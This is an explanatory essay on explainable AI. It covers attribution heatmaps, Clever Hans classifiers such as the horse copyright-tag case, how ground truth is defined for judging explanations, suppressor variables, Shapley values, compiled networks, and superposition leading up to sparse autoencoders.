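# Linking explanations of neural network internals to human ground-truth knowledge

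## Why a network's explanation may not connect with what people know

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote down. Networks classify photographs, translate text and answer questions, often with high accuracy, but a trained network is a very long list of numbers, and the numbers come without names. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to show people how such a model gets from an input to an output. One of its aims is that people should be able to verify whether the way an AI system decides agrees with their own ground-truth knowledge, meaning what they already know about the matter in hand. (The term "ground truth" can also stand for the facts of the world or for what the network really computes, and these can come apart.)

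The check requires someone who knows what the decision should be based on. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this situation from one where nobody knows, but the model predicts well enough for its explanations to teach specialists something. Its example is a classifier that finds splice sites in gene sequences, where the explanation identifies the base-pair motifs that determine the classification. In both situations, a person has to translate numbers inside a model into a concept, which is a category or property that people can apply to new cases, such as "striped" or "past tense".

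### From pixels to a score and back

A network works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. For a photograph, the list that enters at the bottom holds the colour values of the pixels, and the list that leaves at the top holds one score per category: so much for "horse", so much for "car". In between sit the neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers $a_i$ that reach it from the layer below by weights $w_{ij}$, adds up the products and a constant $b_j$, and puts the sum through a simple function $g$, which often just replaces negative values with zero:

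$$a_j = g\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

The result $a_j$ is the neuron's activation on that photograph. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the scores at the top match the categories people gave the training images. A unit is any part of a network that yields one number for each input. The simplest unit is a neuron, but a weighted combination of many neurons is also one. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. Training favours features that help produce the right scores, whether or not people have a word for them.

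Attribution runs in the opposite direction, from the score back to the input. It gives each pixel or unit a number for how much it contributed to the prediction, and when researchers draw these numbers over the image they get a heatmap. One widely used method is layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the score for "horse" and hands it down layer by layer. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons below in proportion to what each of them supplied, so that a neuron $i$ collects

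$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

where, in the basic version, $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$. If a neuron holds a relevance of 6, and two neurons below supplied 2 and 1 of its input, they receive 4 and 2. In the ideal case nothing gets lost on the way, and the relevances of all pixels add up to the score itself.

Sensitivity analysis, another attribution method, measures how much the network's output score would change if a pixel changed slightly, not how much the pixel contributed to that score. Lapuschkin and colleagues show the difference on a network that plays the video game Breakout. Relevance was assigned to the ball, while sensitivity was highest around the ball, in the places where moving it would have changed the output score most.

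### The horse and the copyright tag

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in twenty classes from a yearly image recognition competition. One was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a far larger and more varied collection, and then adapted to the PASCAL classes. The other, a Fisher vector classifier, became the more famous of the two.

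A Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model, not a neural network, but it also works in stages, so relevance can be passed back through it. It describes the edge patterns in many small patches of the image, compares each description with 256 typical patterns from the training set, and records the average deviations in a long list. It does this separately for eight areas: the whole image, three strips and four quarters. The resulting list has roughly 330,000 entries per photograph, each treated like a unit in a network. A linear classifier then weights the entries and adds them up. To pass relevance back through these stages, Bach and colleagues needed a stabilising constant, which means the totals no longer match exactly. They also spread the relevance of each patch evenly over its pixels, which makes the heatmaps coarser than the network's. The heatmaps still carry information,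 since the score fell faster when the researchers disturbed the image in order of relevance than when they did so in random order.

Across all twenty classes, the network had a mean average precision of 72.12%, against 59.99% for the other model. Average precision measures how well a model ranks images that contain the object above images that do not. For horses, the two models were nearly level, at 81.60% and 80.45%. Someone looking only at these scores would have concluded that both models had learned about equally well what a horse looks like.

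The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while most of the relevance in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap fell on a small copyright tag in the lower left corner of the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues found such tags on about a fifth of the benchmark's horse photographs, where they had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. When they edited the tag out of a picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's answer stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's answer became "horse".

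Researchers call a model a Clever Hans predictor when it gives right answers by relying on an irrelevant cue in the data. The name comes from a horse that was celebrated around 1900 for doing arithmetic but actually got its answers from the questioner's reactions.

Retellings tend to oversimplify the case slightly. The tag cannot account for the whole score, because four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps automatically, they found four groups: horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and the wooden hurdles of show jumping. They also note that inferring a horse from the tag is valid within this dataset. The inference conflicts only with what people know about horses outside it.

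The problem persists in models that came after Fisher vectors. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examined CLIP, a general-purpose image model that learned by matching pictures with text and on which others build their own classifiers. CLIP represented two photographs of garbage trucks as similar largely because of the lettering of a logo in the lower left corner. A truck classifier built on CLIP got 85.0% right on the original images and 80.5% when every image carried a logo, which made the logo useless as a clue. The loss was moderate, and two other models in the same comparison relied on the truck itself. The problem was worse in PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. A COVID-19 classifier built on it reached 88.6% accuracy on chest X-rays overall, but in the more varied of its two data sources it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients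 without the disease. The heatmaps highlighted text annotations on the scans.

### What a heatmap leaves to its reader

In the horse case, attribution successfully led people to the tag, but the heatmap marked only a patch of pixels. People had to recognize that the patch contained lettering and that the lettering was a copyright notice, and they had to know that a copyright notice has no bearing on whether an animal is a horse.

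The introductory chapter *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) lists the gap between explanations and human concepts among the field's open questions. Heatmaps show that particular pixels matter but do not relate them to more abstract concepts such as the objects or the scene. The reader has to interpret the heatmap, which the chapter calls "difficult and erroneous". The chapter also notes that a heatmap scores each part of the input without showing whether two parts matter separately or only together. If it marks both a horse and its rider as relevant, a reader cannot tell whether the horse alone would have led to the same prediction.

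The same chapter distinguishes explanations of learned representations, which describe what a unit responds to regardless of the prediction, from explanations of individual predictions, which identify the pixels or units that contributed but not what they stand for. Connecting a network's explanation to what people know can require both kinds for the same part of the model, as in "the model called this a horse because of the copyright tag." Samek and Müller saw first steps in methods that group heatmaps and methods that measure which concepts hidden units encode, and left more advanced constructions to future work.

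### A human model, a machine model and the mapping between them

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, give the missing step a formal place. They write with medicine in mind, but their scheme is general. A statement, for instance a diagnosis, is a function

$$s = f(r, k, c)$$

of representations $r$ of some unknown fact, of prior knowledge $k$, and of context $c$. For a doctor, $k$ includes tacit knowledge that she could not spell out, and $c$ is the physical setting in which she decides. For a machine, $k$ is whatever the algorithm embeds and $c$ is the technical environment in which it runs. The unknown fact is the ground truth, here in the sense of how things stand in the world. People try to capture it with a human model $m_h$, machines with a machine model $m_m$.

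Ideally, the human statement $s_h$ and the machine statement $s_m$ would be identical, both would fit the ground truth, and the human and machine models would match. Holzinger and co-authors give two reasons why this fails in practice. First, the ground truth is not always well defined, especially in diagnosis. Second, human scientific models are often based on an understanding of causal mechanisms, while successful machine models typically use correlation or related ideas such as similarity and distance.

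From this they derive two terms, explainability and causability. Explainability, in their technical sense, highlights the parts of the machine's representations and model that were relevant to a decision, without reference to the human model. Causability is the extent to which an explanation gives a user a specified level of causal understanding, effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily, in a specified context of use. They also propose a questionnaire to measure it, the System Causability Scale. An earlier article, *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019), describes explainability as a property of a system and causability as a property of a person. When a person explains her own statement, the explanation already refers to a human model. When the statement comes from a machine, either the explanation has to rest on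 a causal model, which most machine learning does not offer, or somebody has to define a mapping between $m_m$ and $m_h$.

The horse photograph with the tag fits the scheme well. The person and the classifier both correctly answer "horse", so $s_h = s_m$, but their models have little in common. A benchmark score compares statements with the ground truth, image by image, and never compares the models, which is why a decade of scoring did not expose the classifier's reliance on the tag. A heatmap is explainability in the technical sense because it shows which parts of $r_m$ were relevant. The researchers turned it into causal understanding by mapping a patch of pixels to "copyright tag" in their heads.

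The scheme's obvious weakness is that the function $f$ only lists ingredients and cannot be computed. Neither article explains how to construct the mapping or how to recognise a bad one. Breaking the mapping into parts helps with both.

### Where the mapping can break

Part of linking an explanation to human knowledge is giving a unit a label, a word or phrase proposed as its meaning. Suppose that one entry of the Fisher vector responds to the edge pattern of the copyright lettering. An analyst collects the photographs on which this entry is highest, finds that most of them show horses, and labels it "horse". The label describes most of the photographs but not what the unit responds to. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) gives a subtler case, in which a heatmap highlights the teeth of a twenty-year-old as the reason for the prediction "young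 adult". The relevant feature may be the whiteness of the teeth or the person's smile. Both occupy the same pixels, so a sharper heatmap would not show which one it is.

A unit's label can be correct even if the prediction doesn't depend on that unit. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag, the relevance on the rest of the picture stayed the same, but the classifier stopped answering "horse". The evidence it drew from the animal and the surroundings was too weak to decide the answer. Someone who had found entries that respond to horses' legs could have labelled them correctly and still wrongly concluded that the classifier recognises horses by their legs. The edited pictures are better evidence here than the heatmaps because they show how the answer changes when the supposed cause, the tag, is removed from a horse picture or added to a car picture. But these are single pictures, and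 the evidence that the classifier generally relied on the tag is the average heatmap for the class, which was also strongest in the lower left.

People can look at an accurate explanation and still miss what it shows. The deep network that did well in the horse comparison also had a Clever Hans strategy. It accepts only square images, so its makers had filled the borders of oblong ones by repeating the outermost pixels. On aeroplane pictures this mostly produces plain blue margins, which the network had learned to use as a sign of aeroplanes. The heatmaps showed this, but researchers who inspected them by eye for all twenty classes missed it, and only the automatic grouping revealed it. Changing how the borders were filled then strongly affected the network's output. A copyright tag is easier to spot because it is compact, appears where nothing else does, and is something any reader can recognise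 as irrelevant.

The manifesto by Longo and colleagues lists 27 open problems, several of which Samek and Müller had left open four years earlier. Longo and colleagues write that attribution maps indicate only where the relevant information is, and people must still give it a meaning. They describe an "interpretation gap" that is small for an image of a horse but much larger for a biological sequence or a set of sensor readings, where most readers have no concepts ready to apply. They also criticize the usual way of closing this gap more harshly than Samek and Müller did. In their view, many authors assume a heatmap suffices because one can build a narrative around it, but such narratives rest on experts' intuitions and are sometimes elaborate guesses.

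The manifesto proposes explaining predictions in concepts from the start, so that a person learns that the shape of the whiskers separates cats from dogs and does not have to work it out from scattered pixels. It does not present this as a finished solution, because concepts that users define may be incomplete or inaccurate, and some differ between cultures or between people with a stake in the decision. Going beyond the horse case, the manifesto also conjectures that increasingly capable systems may come to use concepts that nobody can convey to humans, though it cites no classifier in which this has happened. If the conjecture is right, the mapping between machine model and human model would be difficult to construct for some features and would not exist for others.

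## Deciding what counts as ground truth

Judging a mapping between a machine's model and a person's model requires a ground truth to compare it against. "Ground truth" can mean facts about the world, people's judgments, or the computation the network performs, and an explanation can match one of these while contradicting another.

Suppose a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays has learned to rely on a marker that portable X-ray machines leave on the image. The marker helps predict pneumonia because hospital staff use those machines for patients too ill to leave their beds. The facts of the world include whether a patient has pneumonia and which parts of the image are associated with the disease. Human judgment is what a radiologist would conclude and point to, such as a cloudy area in the lung. The network's computation is how it turns the image into a score, which the marker raises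 a great deal and the cloudy area hardly at all. The radiologist can misdiagnose the patient, and the network can reach the right diagnosis for a reason no radiologist would accept.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the network computes, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what people expect or believe. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes tests of the two by where the reference answer comes from. If researchers generated the data so that only one reason can be correct, comparing an explanation with that reason measures faithfulness, which DFKI calls fidelity. If the reference comes from human annotators, the comparison measures plausibility. DFKI describes using human annotations as more common and less reliable.

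In the X-ray example, suppose a radiologist outlines the cloudy area, and an explanation's score is the share of its relevance that falls inside the outline. An explanation that puts 90% of the relevance on the marker and 5% on the cloudy area scores 0.05, while one that puts 80% on the cloudy area scores 0.80. Yet the first explanation is correct and the second is false, because the network relies on the marker. The second would encourage the hospital to trust a network that will fail once the hospital buys machines that leave no marker. A benchmark that ranks explanation methods by this score therefore favours those that make a flawed model look sensible.

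Such scoring can reasonably be defended on the grounds that an accurate model probably uses the intended evidence, since it is hard to give right answers on many varied cases without using whatever makes them right. If the model does use that evidence, a faithful explanation will point to it, and a method that often points elsewhere is probably at fault. DFKI identifies the model's use of the intended evidence as the central assumption behind comparisons with any reference answer, planted or human. It also relays the common precaution of scoring only cases that the model gets right with sufficient confidence.

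Filtering for correct answers does not help against a shortcut. The horse classifier of the previous section was right about the tagged photographs because of the tag, so the filter would have kept exactly the misleading cases. The premise also fails when the surroundings of an object predict it well. For example, some image classifiers miss a cow on a beach and report sheep on an empty green hillside. The premise fails too when any one of several pieces of evidence would be enough but the annotators marked only one, or when the model has found a real pattern that people do not know about. In that last case, an expert may reject a correct explanation, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization*.

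High accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data is therefore weak evidence for the premise, because the shortcut works there too. High accuracy on data where the cue no longer predicts the answer is much stronger evidence, but someone has to suspect the cue before they can collect such data.

### What people can supply, and what it costs

The easiest human reference to obtain is a segmentation mask, an outline of an object in a picture, when a dataset already includes one. Researchers often reuse masks or rectangular boxes that annotators drew for other purposes. Otherwise someone has to trace every picture by hand. A mask shows where the object is, but not which parts of it justify the answer. A network may recognize a cow from its head alone, and an explanation that correctly highlights only the head will lose points if the score requires it to cover the whole cow.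 The main object in a photograph is also so often in the middle that always pointing at the centre does well on some of these tests.

Expert annotation comes closer to capturing the reasons for a judgment, because experts mark what they would rely on. However, an expert must spend time on every case, and the annotations leave out anything the expert knows but cannot describe or mark.

An ontology is a formal list of concepts and their relations, such as "a beagle is a dog". Most of the work in building one is getting specialists to agree on the list. Researchers can then apply it to any number of cases and use it to decide whether a unit labeled "dog" should respond to beagles. But an ontology contains no information about particular pictures, so someone still has to match the pictures to its entries.

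Reference measurements, such as a laboratory test, a tissue sample or the later course of an illness, come closest to the facts. They can be slow, expensive or invasive, and hospitals tend to have them mainly for patients a doctor already suspected were ill. They also establish only the diagnosis, so a tissue sample can prove that a patient has cancer but can't show which pixels of the scan indicate it.

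Experts disagree, and how researchers handle the disagreement changes what a score means. Suppose two radiologists outline the same lesion and their outlines overlap by 70%. A heatmap that overlaps with either outline by 70% matches it as well as the other radiologist's outline does. If one explanation method reaches 72% against the first radiologist's outline and another reaches 75%, the difference may reflect her drawing habits more than the quality of the methods. A majority vote gives a single reference but hides the disagreement. It is more informative to keep all the annotations and report how well the experts match each other alongside how well the method matches them. Discussion among the experts can resolve disagreements caused by oversight, but not those caused by different definitions of the disease.

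Sometimes there is no settled answer, which Holzinger and colleagues describe as a particular problem in medical diagnosis. Scoring explanations against one doctor's label then treats a convention as a fact. Researchers can wait for evidence that settles the diagnosis, such as the patient's response to treatment. They can also test only whether an explanation is faithful to the network's computation, which is definite even when the diagnosis is uncertain.

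### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid annotators by making the data themselves, so that they know which part of each input determines the right answer. The best-known example for images is the benchmark in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020), which builds on CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with questions about them. Each of the benchmark's 10,000 images shows three to ten objects on a plain grey surface, varying in colour, material, size and shape. A question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" concerns a single object, and researchers can get the exact pixels it covers from the program that drew the scene. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions like this one and 100,000 complex ones.

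This design has two advantages over photographs. The background carries no information about the answer, and the question decides which object matters, so a method cannot do well by highlighting whatever stands out. Arras and colleagues trained a network that answers 98.2% of the simple questions correctly and then compared ten explanation methods on it. Their main score, relevance mass accuracy, is the share of all relevance that lies inside the mask:

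$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{R_{\text{within}}}{R_{\text{total}}}$$

A second score takes the $K$ most relevant pixels, where $K$ is the size of the mask, and counts what fraction of them lies inside it. The two scores rank the methods similarly. These are the average mass accuracies of five methods on correctly answered simple questions:

| Method | Only the object in question | All objects in the scene |
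|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient (sensitivity analysis) | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Integrated gradients adds up the network's sensitivities along a path from an uninformative image to the real one. Guided backpropagation is a variant of sensitivity analysis that discards negative signals during the backward pass, and Grad-CAM makes a coarse map at a late layer and enlarges it. The middle column is the most informative. Since the background is plain, even a filter that only detects edges should put much of its relevance on objects, but it could not distinguish the object the question is about from the others.

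The ranking deserves some caution. Arras and colleagues tuned each method on the same masks they used for scoring, and the settings matter a lot. Integrated gradients drops from 0.71 to 0.27 if the path starts from a black image, as its inventors proposed. Samek, a co-author, also helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, the top-ranked method. An earlier test scrambled a network's weights and checked whether the heatmap changed. It gave nearly the opposite result, with Grad-CAM passing and guided backpropagation failing. Arras and colleagues suspect that the scrambling was too far removed from the real prediction task. But the tests also measure different things, since a heatmap can highlight the right object and still depend too little on what the network has learned.

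The benchmark also assumes that an accurate network uses the intended evidence, which Arras and colleagues checked. An object's colour is visible only on the object, so a network that reliably names the colour must be using those pixels. On colour questions alone, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.87, about the same as on all simple questions. This is good evidence that the network uses pixels from the right object, though not that it uses no others. It could, for instance, infer shapes from shadows, which the masks leave out. Scores also rose with the network's confidence (to 0.90 for layer-wise relevance propagation on the most confident answers), so part of the shortfall may come from the network's real uncertainty between objects.

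For complex questions, someone still had to decide which objects count as relevant. If a question asks for the colour of the shiny cube that is the same size as the brown sphere, the evidence might be just the cube and the sphere, or every object one has to compare with them. Arras and colleagues made three masks per question, from strict to inclusive. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.82, 0.84 and 0.91 on these masks, respectively.

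### An input that helps without being informative

CLEVR-XAI treats the relevant part of an input as the part that contains the answer. A two-line example, which appears in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), shows why this does not work in general. Let $z$ be the target, let $d$ be a disturbance that has nothing to do with $z$, and let the model receive two inputs:

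$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best linear rule is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $z$ exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, even though $x_2$ on its own carries no information about $z$. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another input.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a patient's sex is a suppressor. A blood marker reveals a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately, so it gives sex a substantial weight.

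A suppressor can even get a larger weight than the informative input. Haufe and colleagues analyse a variant in which the two inputs share only part of their noise. If the noise terms have correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ for the informative input and $s_2$ for the suppressor, the suppressor's weight is $c\,s_1/s_2$ times that of the informative input, with the opposite sign. For example, if the correlation is 0.8 and the informative input is twice as noisy as the suppressor, the suppressor's weight is 1.6 times as large in magnitude.

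If $z = 3$ and $d = 5$, then $x_1 = 8$ and $x_2 = 5$. Basic layer-wise relevance propagation gives 8 to $x_1$ and −5 to $x_2$, which add up to the output of 3. Is it right to mark $x_2$?

If the explanation is about the model, it should include $x_2$, because an explanation without $x_2$ would describe a different rule. With $x_1$ held at 8, raising $x_2$ from 5 to 6 lowers the output from 3 to 2, and replacing $x_2$ with an average value of 0 changes the output to 8.

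If the explanation is about the target, marking $x_2$ is a mistake. A doctor who sees a high score for sex may conclude that the disease depends on sex. Wilming and colleagues add that a doctor who knows it does not may instead throw out a sound model. They therefore propose, as a minimum requirement, that an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Haufe and colleagues call this the statistical association property and regard it as necessary but not sufficient for using explanations to check models, make discoveries or choose treatments.

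They also question the first reading. An analyst can change $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed, but this never happens in the data. When $d$ changes in the world, both inputs change together and the output stays at $z$, because the model subtracts $d$. It is therefore unclear in what sense the model bases its decision on $x_2$. The same doubt applies to a hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex. It may be discriminating, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another input.

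One reading requires the explanation to match the network's computation, and the other requires it to match the facts of the world. The choice depends on what the reader wants to do. An engineer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to see $x_2$ marked, while a scientist looking for correlates of a disease needs it left out. A regulator who examines the hiring model needs to know what role the input plays, which a single importance score does not show. Tests that remove an input and measure the drop in the model's performance cannot show which reading to use. Removing $x_2$ makes the predictions worse, so any method that marks it does well on these tests. Haufe and colleagues consider this a flaw in the tests. By the definition of faithfulness used here, the tests are right about the computation, and the error is to take the score as a finding about the disease.

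### How explanation methods treat suppressors

Wilming and colleagues turned the example into a benchmark of 8-by-8-pixel images. A signal that depends on the class occupies the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor that is independent of the class occupies the upper left and upper right. This makes the upper right corner a suppressor region, meaning that it is independent of the class but a model can use it to remove the distractor from the upper left. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They then measured how well each explanation method separated class-related pixels from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

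At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost always right, but many of the explanations were wrong by this standard. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case, and two methods that shuffle one input at a time levelled off at a score of around 0.6. Layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well, but it gave much less importance to the corner with only signal than to the corner with only distractor. Only the methods that measure how each input varies with the model's output across the data approached a perfect score. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) later derived formulas for many popular methods and found that most give a suppressor non-zero importance when the noise in the inputs is correlated.

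These results depend on the chosen standard. A linear classifier's weights describe it completely, apart from a constant, and they also highlighted the upper right corner. An exact account of the model therefore scores poorly on the benchmark, much as an exact account of the X-ray network scores poorly against human annotations. The benchmark does show that people cannot read these methods' scores as statements about the world. It is uncertain how often suppressors matter in real applications, and Wilming and colleagues do not claim that their numbers apply there.

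Computing attributions differently might give the second reading. An input's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected output when that input becomes known, averaged over all orders in which the inputs could become known. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions. The interventional version fills in the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, while the observational version fills them in with values that are likely given the known ones. For a model that predicts loan defaults, the interventional version was better at finding which inputs to change to lower an applicant's predicted risk. For a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational version recovered more of those 40. Chen and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is true to the model, the observational version is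 true to the data, and the choice between them should depend on the application.

Being true to the data in this sense shrinks the suppressor's attribution but does not make it zero. Suppose that $z$ and $d$ are normally distributed around 0 with equal spread. If we know only that $x_1$ is 8, our best estimate of $z$ is 4. Learning that $x_2$ is 5 then lowers the estimate to 3, a change of −1. If we learn $x_2$ first, the estimate stays at 0, because $x_2$ alone carries no information about $z$. The observational Shapley value of $x_2$ is the average of these two changes, −0.5, whereas the interventional value is −5.

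Martin and Haufe (2026) trace the problem to a missing piece of human knowledge in *cc-Shapley*. In their example, a patient has breakfast before a diabetes test, and the blood glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. A reading of 129 is just what one expects from a healthy patient who ate 110 grams, and also from a diabetic patient who ate 10 grams. Given the reading, a bigger breakfast makes diabetes less likely, and the ordinary Shapley values duly show carbohydrates lowering the probability of diabetes. Nobody would recommend a large breakfast as protection. People see through the result because they know that breakfast and diabetes both raise glucose and that breakfast does not cause or prevent diabetes on the day of the test.

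Martin and Haufe build this knowledge into the calculation. Their version treats the other inputs as if someone had set them by hand. This removes the link between breakfast and diabetes that observing the glucose level creates, and the importance of breakfast drops to zero. But someone must supply a diagram of what causes what, so the explanation already depends on part of the knowledge of the world that people wanted to check it against.

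Scoring each input by its own association with the target would take less computation and would give the suppressor a score of zero, but it would miss inputs that matter only in combination. For example, if the target is 1 exactly when two coin flips differ, neither flip alone helps predict the target, even though the two together determine it.

### A watermark whose role is known

Planted data can also show whether heatmaps reflect what a model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained models on photographs of cats and dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the same translucent watermark, so it was a clue to the class. In the second, half of each had it, so it was no clue. In the third, no training image had it. The models from the first condition did learn to rely on the watermark, since their performance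 fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on test images where it no longer indicated the class.

The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. Five attribution methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation with the settings that had exposed the horse classifier's tag, gave pixels under the watermark roughly twice the average importance in all three conditions. The presence of the mark in a test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, while whether it had been a clue in training explained 2% or 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps mainly highlight whatever is visually prominent.

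Some of these results may have another explanation. Models that had never seen the mark did slightly worse on marked pictures (0.87 instead of 0.90 when half of the pictures had it), so the mark did affect their output, and a faithful heatmap should show some of that effect. Models that had seen the mark equally often on cats and dogs may have used it as a suppressor. Clark and colleagues also discarded the sign of each score, so the scores don't show which class the mark favoured.

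A further experiment gives stronger evidence. They reversed the colour code, so that bright pixels had low numbers, and retrained the models. The pictures showed the same things and the models performed equally well, but two of the methods now gave the marked area less importance than the same area without a mark. One was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that multiplies weights by input values, so a pixel with a value near zero can receive little relevance whatever it depicts. This is another reason to trust the edited photographs over the heatmaps for the horse classifier.

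### Networks built to run a known algorithm

With planted data, researchers know what a model should use, but they still have to infer what it does use. They can remove that uncertainty by building the network around an algorithm they chose. In 2023 Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that translates short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. One such program computes the fraction of symbols that are an "x" up to each position in a text. The compiler assigns every variable of the program its own place in the network's activations. An explanation that places the running fraction anywhere else is wrong, and researchers can check this without relying on human judgment.

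Compiled networks are unnaturally tidy because they are not trained. Most of their weights are zero, and their variables do not overlap unless someone compresses the network afterwards. A method could therefore succeed on them and fail on an ordinary network. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) addresses this by training networks to follow a given algorithm. During training, Gupta and colleagues run the network on two inputs and copy the activations that should hold a certain variable from one run into the other. The network must then change its output as the algorithm would if that variable had changed. Copying activations that belong to no variable must not change the output. The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary trained networks, yet the algorithm is known.

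The collection includes a network for a small language task, completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the same year, Thurnherr and Scheurer added more compiled networks with TracrBench, a set of 121 programs, many written by a language model and then checked by people.

Such networks provide the most reliable ground truth for faithfulness, but only for algorithms that people can write down. Their variables all have human names from the start, so a method that finds every one of them may still fail on a network that learned its own variables.

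## Choosing which part of the network to explain

Unlike a compiled network, an ordinary trained network doesn't come with a list of its variables and their locations, so an analyst must first choose what to label. The candidates are single neurons, directions, the features of a sparse autoencoder, and subspaces of several dimensions. Each choice assumes something about how the network stores concepts.

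An analyst could also work only with the input, labeling the pixels or words that an attribution method marks. Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that this works tolerably for photographs, because a patch of an image has only a few closely related interpretations, such as a dog's ear or the texture of its fur. It works less well for words, because a language model that relies on "Socrates" in a syllogism may be responding to a famous name, the subject of a premise or a capital letter.

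### Single neurons and superposition

Neurons are the obvious choice because nobody has to construct them. Labelling them relies on the assumption that each concept has its own neuron, but neurons in language models are typically polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

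Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose values can be negative, and must represent three concepts: horse, lettering and snow. It can space three directions 120° apart:

$$v_{\text{horse}} = (0.71,\ 0.71), \quad v_{\text{lettering}} = (-0.97,\ 0.26), \quad v_{\text{snow}} = (0.26,\ -0.97)$$

The network's activations on a photograph are the sum of the directions of the concepts in it. To recover a concept from the activations, one multiplies them by the concept's direction, number by number, and adds the products.

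| In the photograph | Activations | Horse reading | Lettering reading | Snow reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Snow | (0.26, −0.97) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Horse and lettering | (−0.26, 0.97) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A concept that occurs alone has a reading at full strength, and the next layer can replace the negative readings for the other concepts with zero. When horse and lettering occur together, each reads 0.5 because each subtracts half its strength from the other's reading, an effect called interference. If all three concepts are present, their activations cancel, and the next layer receives the same input as if the photograph contained none of them.

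Neither neuron can be labelled with a single concept. The first is positive for both horses and snow, so a value of 0.26 may come from snow or from a faint horse.

The arrangement works well when concepts are rare. If each of three concepts appears independently in 1% of photographs, about 3% of photographs contain at least one of them, but only 0.03% contain two or more. Interference is also much weaker in a large layer. With 2,304 neurons, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so the layer can represent far more than 2,304 concepts as long as few occur at once.

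### Directions

Taking a direction as the unit drops the requirement that a concept have its own neuron. It assumes only that the concept's strength corresponds to how far the activations extend along one line. The survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describes early support from image networks, where a weighted combination of filters represented a concept better than a single filter did. (A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in the image.)

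To find a concept's direction, researchers can train a linear classifier to separate the activations for examples with the concept from those for examples without it. The concept's direction is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. But someone has to think of the concept first, so this method could not have revealed a copyright tag that nobody suspected. The direction also reflects whatever else distinguishes the two sets of examples. A "horse" direction trained on the benchmark photographs would probably respond partly to the tag's lettering.

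### How a sparse autoencoder makes its list

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without examples or names. It is a second network that rewrites the activations $x$ of the first as a sum of a few entries from a long list. Researchers usually call these entries features, which presupposes that the first network represents them. The encoder gives every entry an activation, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

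$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

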